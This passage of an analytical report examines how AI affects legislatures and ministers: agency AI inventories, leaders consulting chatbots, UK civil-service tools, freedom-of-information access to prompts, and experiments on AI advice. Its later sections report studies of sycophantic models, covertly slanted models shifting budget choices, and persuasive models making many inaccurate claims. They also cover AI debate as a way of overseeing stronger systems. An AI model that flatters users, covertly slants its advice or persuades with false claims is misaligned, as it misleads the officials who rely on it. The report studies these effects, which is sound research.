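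Congress seems unlikely to pay for much of this soon. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, a newsletter by advocates of a stronger Congress, says that the House's spending bill for fiscal 2027 mostly leaves such investments out. It also reports that on 16 June 2026, AI programs gathering data visited Congress.gov, the public website for bills, so heavily that it began to crash. When the Library made visitors prove they were human, 98 per cent of the traffic disappeared.

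### What the executive has

Federal agencies have gone further than Congress. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses that 41 agencies reported in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Generative AI use grew even faster at first. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. According to FedScoop, the 2025 inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, so it misses some of the largest users.

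These totals exaggerate how much AI the agencies use daily. Of the uses in the 2025 inventory whose stage is known, nearly 60 per cent are pilots or have not started. Agencies report their own uses, and clearer instructions led them to report more. Five large agencies account for over half of the total, while the 11 small agencies that took part reported 60 uses altogether. A small regulator may therefore be no better equipped than the committee that oversees it.

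The executive branch has far more money than the legislature, but the difference is hard to interpret. The White House requested $75.7 billion for civilian agencies' information technology in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop. The Congressional Research Service puts the request for the entire legislative branch, including its police and buildings, at $8.5 billion. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) reports that the Defense Department holds 98.9 per cent of the potential value of federal AI contracts, or $90.7 billion, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies. Potential value is the most that the government might eventually pay, so it is not comparable with the $71,000 that House offices spent in three months. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) finds that only 28 of 441 agencies have any AI contracts, up from 17 in 2022.

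Most of this money does not give the executive an advantage over Congress. Health and medical services account for nearly half of the AI uses that the Department of Veterans Affairs reported, and a better hospital appointment system does not help the department mislead a committee. The executive's advantage comes from combining AI with records that Congress does not have. An agency can ask a model to find every late payment in its files, but a committee can ask only about the late payments that the agency has disclosed.

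Congress also has to oversee the agencies' AI systems, which are a new kind of service knowledge. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the "high-impact" systems in use lacked some of the required information about how the agency limits their risks. A committee that wants to know why one of them flagged a person for investigation may find that the agency has not written down what it tested, and the agency may not know the reason either. Contractors helped build 72 per cent of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details, and the government has posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise since the start of 2025.

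On this evidence, AI narrows the knowledge gap between Congress and the executive where the relevant documents are public and Congress lacked people to read them. It does not narrow the gap in service knowledge, and it widens the gap where agencies adopt systems that Congress cannot inspect. Much of the strain on the drafting office comes from members' own aides and from lobbyists, so Congress could reduce it without having to prevail over the executive. For example, it could ask anyone who submits an AI draft to include a plain statement of what the bill should do.

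Some campaigners are more pessimistic. Wilson, whose testimony is the source of the phrase "widening capacity gap", said that the agencies supporting Congress lack the innovation offices and AI coordination that executive agencies have, leaving a deficit that Congress "will never overcome". The testimony includes no measurement of the gap, and the POPVOX Foundation has an interest in the claim because it trains congressional staff and was asking for a new public office to do similar work. However, it takes no money from AI suppliers, and a public training office might leave it with less to do. Newlen also gave his warning while asking for a larger budget.

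The foundation's most specific evidence is Wilson's statement that the House can take more than a year to authorise a tool, because low-risk updates go through the same security review as systems that handle constituents' data. If suppliers replace their models every few months, staff who follow the rules will often be using an old model. Those who want the current one have a reason to use it privately, where nobody can check what they put into it.

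### Parliaments that leave drafting to the government

These effects would differ in Britain's House of Commons. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that civil servants play a larger part in developing policy in a parliamentary system than in the United States. In Britain, government lawyers draft most of the bills that become law. An AI-written bill from an ordinary member is less of a burden on these lawyers because, without government support, it will seldom get far enough to need their attention.

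MPs have more to gain from using AI to read documents. A present-day system working from published audits could have helped the committee that questioned Iain Duncan Smith challenge his timetable for Universal Credit, but it could not have helped the committee discover the programme's restart.

AI could also shift work in the other direction, from parliament to the departments. MPs can put written questions to ministers, and officials must prepare the replies. A member who once wrote ten questions a week could have AI produce a hundred. Officials might then answer more questions with standard phrases, or use AI to write the answers, and the member would learn less from each. A few questions that followed up on evasive answers would probably be more useful, and AI could help find the evasions.

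The Bundestag has a better opportunity because a quarter of its members can demand an inquiry with access to files. A ministry can respond by handing over more pages than the committee can read. An AI system that searches 50,000 pages for every mention of a cancelled contract would make that tactic much less effective. The committee would need a closed system for secret files, as the Library of Congress does for confidential requests, and should not get it from the ministry under investigation. Someone would also need to read the pages the search found and a sample of the rest.

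### California's proposed limit

Some legislators worry more about AI replacing their own judgement than about the executive. Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Despite the headline, the proposal would still allow AI to be used for research and some drafting. Krell told NPR that AI can be very helpful for compiling, comparing and summarising laws. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval.

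Legislators elsewhere have used AI openly. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona, had ChatGPT help draft part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings). Clyde Vanel, a New York Democrat, used an AI model in 2023 to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Krell's rule would probably allow both uses, since each man chose the subject and decided to introduce the result. A harder case is a member who asks for "a bill to reduce rents" and introduces whatever comes back after reading only the summary. The member has decided to introduce the bill, but the AI has made most of the choices in it.

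Krell's amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. She did not explain who would determine this, or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that any such restriction needs to be precise about what AI may not do and for whom. Without that precision, a company that disliked a new regulation could demand the legislators' chat records in court. Legislators might respond by keeping no records, which would make their use of AI harder to examine.

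Calo also fears that legislators who always start from an AI draft will never learn to write laws themselves. California's term limits already give members less time to learn. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, shares some of these worries but notes that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. Krell's amendment would apply to a member who let AI make the choices in a bill, but not to one who copied a lobbyist's model bill.

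## Ministers and officials who consult AI

In a ministry, as in a legislature, it can be hard to tell who made the choices in a document. A minister may consult AI herself for a second opinion on her officials' advice. Or her officials may use AI to prepare that advice, so she reads an AI system's analysis under a civil servant's name.

A minister who consults AI herself depends less on her officials for specialist knowledge and more on the system's supplier, but she knows where the answer came from and can ignore it. When her officials use AI, she still depends on them, and also on a system she may not know they used. The added dependence matters little if the official has checked the analysis and could defend it. If he hasn't, he cannot answer her questions about it any better than she could.

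Officials' use of AI can also spoil the minister's second opinion, so she should ask which system they used before she consults one herself.

### Leaders who ask for themselves

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion. He gave the examples of asking what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). Critics replied that voters had elected him and not ChatGPT, though voters had not elected his officials or political advisers either.

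Technology experts worried more specifically that the answers might be wrong and that an American company might use sensitive information to train later models. Kristersson's press secretary said that the prime minister used chatbots as a sounding board and entered nothing security-sensitive. Even so, his questions taken together could reveal his plans, even if no single question was secret. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, argued that governments should instead use purpose-built systems with verified data and audit trails. Tavares runs a company that uses AI to analyse policy, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

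President Trump reportedly spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the decision. In a letter published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia complained that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress.

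Trump reportedly thought Grok was "ingenious" after Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated. This was a poor test of an adviser, because many people could have made the same prediction as Grok, and celebrations among exiles are weak evidence of opinion in Venezuela.

### A patient explainer

In March 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released the seven questions that its secretary of state, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT in his official role (DSIT, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He also asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, how to explain antimatter and "quantum" simply, and, twice, what digital inclusion meant.

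The answer about businesses gave ten reasons, without figures, sources or any order of importance. Kyle could not have based a policy on it. But one reason was that many firms did not know about the government's own schemes, and he could have asked the officials running them how many eligible firms had applied. A list like this can help a minister choose questions even if some of it is wrong.

The best argument for ministers using AI themselves is that it makes them less dependent on their officials. A minister in her first week may not want to ask her permanent secretary what digital inclusion means, especially a second time. A chatbot will explain it at any hour, as often as she likes. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a similar case for legislators. They write that they may prefer a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy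 AI tool under his exclusive control to one who relies on lobbyists. They add that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, including people who want to concentrate power.

The submission on rural buses shows what a minister could gain from consulting AI. From that document alone, an AI system could list the usual ways of running such services, including the council-run option that the official had left out. It could also work out that the extra journeys would cost £4 each, which his averages did not show. The minister would then have two good questions for Monday, although only the official could tell her why he had dropped the council-run option.

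Kyle's seven questions do not show whether he put anything he learned to his officials.

### The Humphrey tools

In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, named after the permanent secretary in *Yes Minister*. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) lists five tools. Consult sorts replies to public consultations, Parlex searches parliamentary debates, Minute transcribes meetings, Redbox summarises policy and helps prepare briefings, and Lex analyses legislation.

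Consult has the most published evidence. It sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of reviewers almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to find a match and each group had one.

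The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which built the tools, gives a fairer figure in *Insights*, its list of evaluations. Reviewers left Consult's suggestions unchanged for 64 to 69 per cent of the replies, which is still above 55 per cent. Consult's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partial matches, was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other. But reviewers who start from a suggested answer may be inclined to keep it.

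The checking was also quick. If 22 hours is the total time the experts spent, they averaged about a second and a half per reply, so they cannot have read them all. In another evaluation, on disability benefits, reviewers averaged 19 seconds per reply. That may be long enough to see whether a theme fits, but not to think about an unfamiliar argument.

Sorting replies by theme shows how common an opinion is, but it can hide an important fact that only one person mentions. If a bus company had written to point out the £4, Consult might have filed its letter under "cost" with hundreds of complaints about fares. The water review reduced this risk by having people read stakeholders' replies in detail. DSIT found the main themes faster when it used the same technology on 800 replies about digital inclusion, but staff still had to read every reply to write the full report.

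Redbox was closer to the work of advising ministers, and 5,330 officials used it at its peak. The government stopped developing it in 2025 because Microsoft and other companies had begun including similar tools in software that departments already bought.

### How much officials use AI

Most civil servants seem to use AI for routine work. The FDA, a civil service union, surveyed more than 2,000 managers in 2025. Nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those said they used it only for basic tasks such as managing meetings. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, also reports that only about 26 per cent of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week. These figures depend on what people admit to, and a senior official told Bowie that many colleagues use ChatGPT on their personal phones.

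Even occasional use can do serious damage. Raskin and Garcia's letter cites reports that earlier in 2026 the US military received intelligence that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Until then, the people planning the operation had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

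Some governments forbid particular uses of AI. Irish departments said in August 2026 that officials could use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). Officials may find such a rule harder to keep as the number of questions grows. In 2024 a Swedish member of parliament, Olle Thorell, used ChatGPT to draft 180 written questions to ministers.

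### What the public registers leave out

In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch investigated how chatbots influence decisions in the German, Swiss and British governments. Its researchers read public registers of AI tools, official guidance and academic studies, sent freedom of information requests, and tested how models responded to prompts an official might write. They describe the results as preliminary.

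The registers list the tools governments have built or bought but contain little about how officials use them to reach decisions. In the summer of 2025, Redbox's more than 6,000 users sent about 30,000 messages a week, or roughly five each, but what they asked is mostly unknown. The Swiss government's GovGPT appeared repeatedly in the press but not on official websites.

In one test, a model drafted replies to emails from the offices of two politicians, Saskia Esken on the centre-left and Friedrich Merz on the centre-right. Both offices asked what the evidence on regulating AI most strongly supported. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's that it favoured caution, both with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the two offices also expressed opposite worries in their emails, so the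 model may have been responding to those.

Some guidance encourages officials to tell a chatbot whom they are briefing. Page and Jenkins found that officials already look for clues to what their minister wants. An official who passes those clues to a chatbot may get evidence that fits the minister's wishes, which would serve the minister badly.

In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when told it came from a university research institute, and 0.58 when told the same words came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model found it implausible that the foundation would make such an argument. That is a reason to check the quotation, but not to think less of the reasoning. If the quotation is genuine, an opponent's concession is especially good evidence, as is a finance ministry's agreement to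 a large flood budget.

Other tests of the same kind showed no such effect. AlgorithmWatch recommends that officials try several prompts for each question and record how they challenged the answers. It also objects that official guidance calls for human oversight without explaining how to spot an answer that is accurate but one-sided. Swapping the names in a prompt, as AlgorithmWatch does, is one way to spot such answers.

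### Albania's AI minister

Albania went furthest, at least in name, when it made Diella its "minister" for AI in September 2025. Diella had begun as a government chatbot that January. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would take on public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama remained legally in charge, since a decree made him responsible for establishing and running the virtual ministry, as Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

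Diella still has no settled role in awarding contracts. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of Rama's plans from the Media and Information Agency, describes a system in which Diella would help write specifications, set spending limits and evaluate bids, while people would still make the decisions. The economy minister aims to introduce AI into procurement by next autumn, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

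Rama presented Diella as a remedy for corruption. But IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that developed it of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The allegations do not concern the contract for Diella, and nobody had been indicted at the time. They still show why an AI system is not impartial merely because it cannot take a bribe. Kayser-Bril points out that someone could alter its code or training data to favour a bidder and leave no trace.

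### Who can obtain the prompts

Weber wanted parliaments to see officials' files. A minister's conversations with an AI system are a new kind of file, and they are better in one respect, because they show how she framed the question as well as the answer she received. AlgorithmWatch's tests suggest that the framing can determine the answer.

British freedom of information law covers these conversations. Kyle's were released because a New Scientist journalist requested them. DSIT refused the first request because separating Kyle's official conversations from the rest would cost too much, but told the journalist how to narrow it. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, announced guidance for public bodies. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the law applies to both prompts and answers when staff use AI for work. If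 the tool keeps past conversations, the public body must search them, and it cannot withhold an answer just because the answer is wrong.

The right to request information does not guarantee disclosure. In April 2025 DSIT refused to release four other ministers' prompts, calling the request "vexatious", a legal term that includes requests that would take too much work to answer. DSIT (2025) said its searches had found a large volume of material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history. The request had not mentioned Kyle, so the department may have reused wording from another refusal.

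Governments can also say that there is nothing to release. Scottish ministers and their special advisers said they did not use AI for government business, according to the Scottish Government's *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* and a similar reply about ministers. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, and his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent one or two hours a day using them, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. If using a chatbot to think about his job does not count as official use, the law will not cover the most important conversations.

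A good argument for giving ministers some privacy is that a minister who expects to read her simplest questions in a newspaper may stop asking them, or ask them on her own phone. In November 2026 a fellow passenger photographed one of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's aides apparently consulting ChatGPT on a train. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that Downing Street said the aide had wanted comments on a draft speech and that Burnham had not used them. A parliament could protect ministers from such embarrassment by letting a small committee read the prompts in confidence after a decision has been made, as Weber proposed for military secrets.

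Legislators have so far obtained little information about their governments' use of AI. When members of Germany's Left party asked about it, the government's October 2025 reply mostly referred them to documents it had already published. In the United States, Raskin and Garcia argued that prompts by Trump and his staff are presidential records that the law requires him to preserve. They asked for a briefing by 11 November but, as members of the House minority, could not compel him to provide one. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, described the demand as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face from a Democratic House. A House majority can subpoena the conversations, but it can obtain them only if they have been preserved.

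## Experiments on how people judge AI advice

If House Democrats ever obtain Trump's conversations with Grok, they will learn what he asked and what it answered, but not whether he would have decided differently without it. Researchers can study that kind of question with experiments in which they give some people AI advice and others none, or secretly slant the advice some receive, and compare the decisions.

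### Advice that fits what officials already think

Automation bias is the habit of following an automated system too readily and discounting information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether users must account for their decisions.

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on automation bias, or over-trust in algorithms, in the Dutch public sector. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Neither the 605 members of the public in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second followed the algorithm more often than the expert. In the second experiment,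 participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this use of stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials unusually alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and civil servants may differ from the public for other reasons.

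*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Adding an explanation to a recommendation made no difference to their trust.

This is sensible behaviour for an experienced officer, who has his own evidence to weigh against the system's. The same behaviour would be less useful to a minister who consults an AI about her officials' estimate, because she gains most when the AI finds a mistake that she and her officials have both missed. If she believes the AI only when it agrees with her, all it can do is make her more confident. But a minister who knows little about software has weaker intuitions about it than an officer has about crime, so she may be more willing to accept a surprising answer.

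A chatbot may not give a minister an independent opinion, because unlike the systems in the Dutch experiments, it can adapt its advice to what she already thinks. The flattering AI in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* advised on tasks drawn from 30 kinds of decision, including whether to support public policies. A minister who trusts advice that fits her view could mistake flattery for confirmation.

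In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about a municipal task, and in some rounds they saw figures from both an organisation's AI and a personal one. They gave weight to both, but kept about a third of the weight on their own initial judgement.

That matters if a department tries to correct for a minister's private chatbot. Suppose the right budget is £90 million and her chatbot suggests £120 million. The department's AI could suggest £60 million so that the two suggestions average £90 million. But if her own first guess was £60 million and she weights all three figures equally, she will settle on £80 million. The experiment tested a correction of this kind, which reduced the average error but did not eliminate it. A minister who discovered that her department was adjusting its figures this way would also have good reason to stop believing them.

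### A mayor's budget and a slanted model

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave people a task closer to a politician's. They recruited 299 Americans online, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and had each play a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed an allocation, discussed it with GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, and then made a final choice. They didn't know that the researchers had told some copies of the model to take a liberal view and others a conservative one.

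The table shows, in percentage points of the budget, how people changed their allocations after talking to a model that leaned away from their party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

With $100 million to spend, the average Democrat moved about $8.4 million out of education and welfare. This figure is the change from each person's first proposal, and some people would have changed their minds after talking to a neutral model too. Fisher and colleagues compared the slanted models with a neutral one and found a clear effect on education in both groups and weaker evidence of an effect on welfare.

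Just over half of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias afterwards, but the model influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. These participants could at best work out the direction of the bias, whereas the minister in the flood-defence example knew the size of her engineers' bias. Fisher and colleagues also caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from noticing the bias.

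The slanted and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative model focused on keeping citizens safe, and the liberal one on a more equitable society. A mayor who checked every factual statement might therefore find nothing wrong, as with the bus submission whose three figures were all correct.

The experiment used an old model with a deliberately strong slant. The money was imaginary, no official or rival objected, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect. But nearly half the participants asked the model how it would divide the budget, and a busy minister could easily ask the same question.

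### More facts, fewer of them true

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group did. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

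Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but the models and instructions that produced the most facts also tended to produce less accurate ones. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions averaged 22.1 claims, of which nearly 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that these combinations would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

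The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims persuaded people, so a minister should not take an answer full of figures as a sign that someone has researched the question.

Checking 22 claims at five minutes each would take nearly two hours, compared with about nine minutes for a typical conversation. Software could do some of this checking. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the model could not have checked a claim about a department's unpublished files.

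These models were instructed to persuade, whereas a minister normally asks an AI advisor for information. The results therefore apply most directly to a chatbot supplied by a lobbyist or an advisor with a hidden slant.

AI is also more persuasive than very good human advocates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, yet AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached in the meantime. Asking for short answers might therefore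 protect a minister somewhat, but she would learn less from them, and even the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

A dilettante's own sense of what is true may not protect her much from false advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true or false answers. When people had little confidence in their first answer, falsehoods persuaded them as well as truths did. Falsehoods were relatively less successful when people were confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. A dilettante is unsure about most of what her advisers discuss, so she is often in the same position as the people who resisted falsehoods least.

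### Two models on opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, as a way to supervise systems that know more than people do. The judge might not find the flaw in an argument herself, but could recognise it when the other system pointed it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read but the human judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. After training, 21 judges took part in the main test. They saw either two copies of a model argue for different answers over three rounds, or a single model argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

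People chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a single AI and 88 per cent with two. They could also tell fairly well which of their judgements to trust. After reading a debate, they were at least 75 per cent confident in their answers to 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those answers were correct.

At least when the judge was an AI, a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate, because the adviser improved most at defending wrong answers. In debates, the AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debater defending the right answer gained more than its opponent.

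Debate can easily outperform an advisor who argues for the wrong answer half the time. But if a real AI advisor were right on 90 per cent of such questions, a minister who simply accepted its answers would do slightly better than the judges who read debates. A debate is worth arranging when she suspects the advisor is biased, or when a mistake would be serious enough to justify a second look.

### What the debates say about Weber's hearings

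Khan and colleagues' experiment resembles the hearings Weber proposed, except that nobody could prosecute the debaters for lying. Software marked each quotation that appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Khan and colleagues thought this essential, because otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could have invented its own consistent version of the story. Access to the files would serve the same purpose in Weber's hearings.

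Letting the judges question the debaters after each round, in another version of the experiment, made no difference to their accuracy, which surprised Khan and colleagues. This seems to count against Weber's faith in questioning, though his hearings included experts who could question the official, and in a debate the rival already does that. When judges faced a single AI defending the wrong answer, their most common mistake was failing to get it to produce the passage that would have exposed it. The MPs who questioned Iain Duncan Smith about Universal Credit had the same trouble. A rival who has read the file would probably help a politician in their position more than the chance to ask more questions.

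Both debaters had read the whole story, like the two fully informed experts in Krishna and Morgan's model. A second AI that saw only what the department chose to release could not correct the first in this way.

### Where debate has failed

The results before and after Khan and colleagues' study were less consistent. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when human debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors with a single adviser in that study happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

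Debate is less reliable when the debaters have no private information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that such debates did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people who already had opinions, as a minister often does. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, and arranged for about half of each group to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6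 per cent. In another group, where a single AI argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the result is much less impressive than 88 per cent, and random guessing would have been right half the time. Although 507 people took part in the five experiments, judging from the percentages, only about 90 read these debates and 80 heard the single adviser. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower and so had more room to improve.

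Carro and colleagues also studied group judgement, which is closer to how a parliamentary committee works. When they combined the answers of people who had read a debate and gave more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy. This suggests that committee members would benefit from writing down their own conclusions before they confer.

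A minister might prefer to have a cheaper AI read the debate and tell her who won. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four worked less well as the gap in ability between the two systems grew.

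### From online participants to ministers

A minister could be harder or easier to mislead than the people in these experiments. She can ask a special adviser to check a claim, which none of the mayors in Fisher and colleagues' experiment could do. She may also know more about the subject, and in the 2026 persuasion experiments AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). But she may have 20 submissions to read over a weekend, while participants had one conversation to think about.

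A minister also has political reasons to want a particular answer. If she has promised a date in the House of Commons, she may resist a sound argument for delay that an online participant would accept, or welcome a weak argument for going ahead. She may also worry about how voters will react to her using AI at all. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed people in Britain about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that AI was hard to understand, challenge or give up, both trust and sense of control fell sharply. A minister might therefore ignore good AI advice to avoid having to defend it in public.

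Giving officials and the public the same task can show how far results from one group apply to the other. In the Dutch experiments, members of the public used advice in line with stereotypes and civil servants did not, so testing only one group would have given the wrong answer about the other. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a test of automation bias that 9,000 members of the public in nine countries had taken. The cadets are future officers but still students, and their reward was a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025, so the date could explain part of any difference between the groups.

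A more direct experiment would give ministers, former ministers and senior advisers real submissions from past decisions, with the names changed. Some submissions would contain a serious error, such as an impossible deadline, and others would be sound, so that participants could not score well by rejecting everything. Participants would have a weekend, a pile of other work and an aide to call on. Researchers would randomly give them the submissions alone or with one of three kinds of help: an AI, an AI that could also search the department's files, or two AIs arguing for and against the recommendation. The researchers would count how often participants found the error before signing and how often they rejected a sound proposal. Each participant would also have to defend the decision to a panel of MPs, to reproduce some of the political pressure.

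The main obstacle would be finding enough people. If 30 per cent of participants found the error with the officials' paper alone and 50 per cent found it with an AI's help, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 186, is roughly twice the number of ministers in the House of Commons. Researchers could reduce the number needed by having each person judge several papers, or they could recruit committee staff as well.
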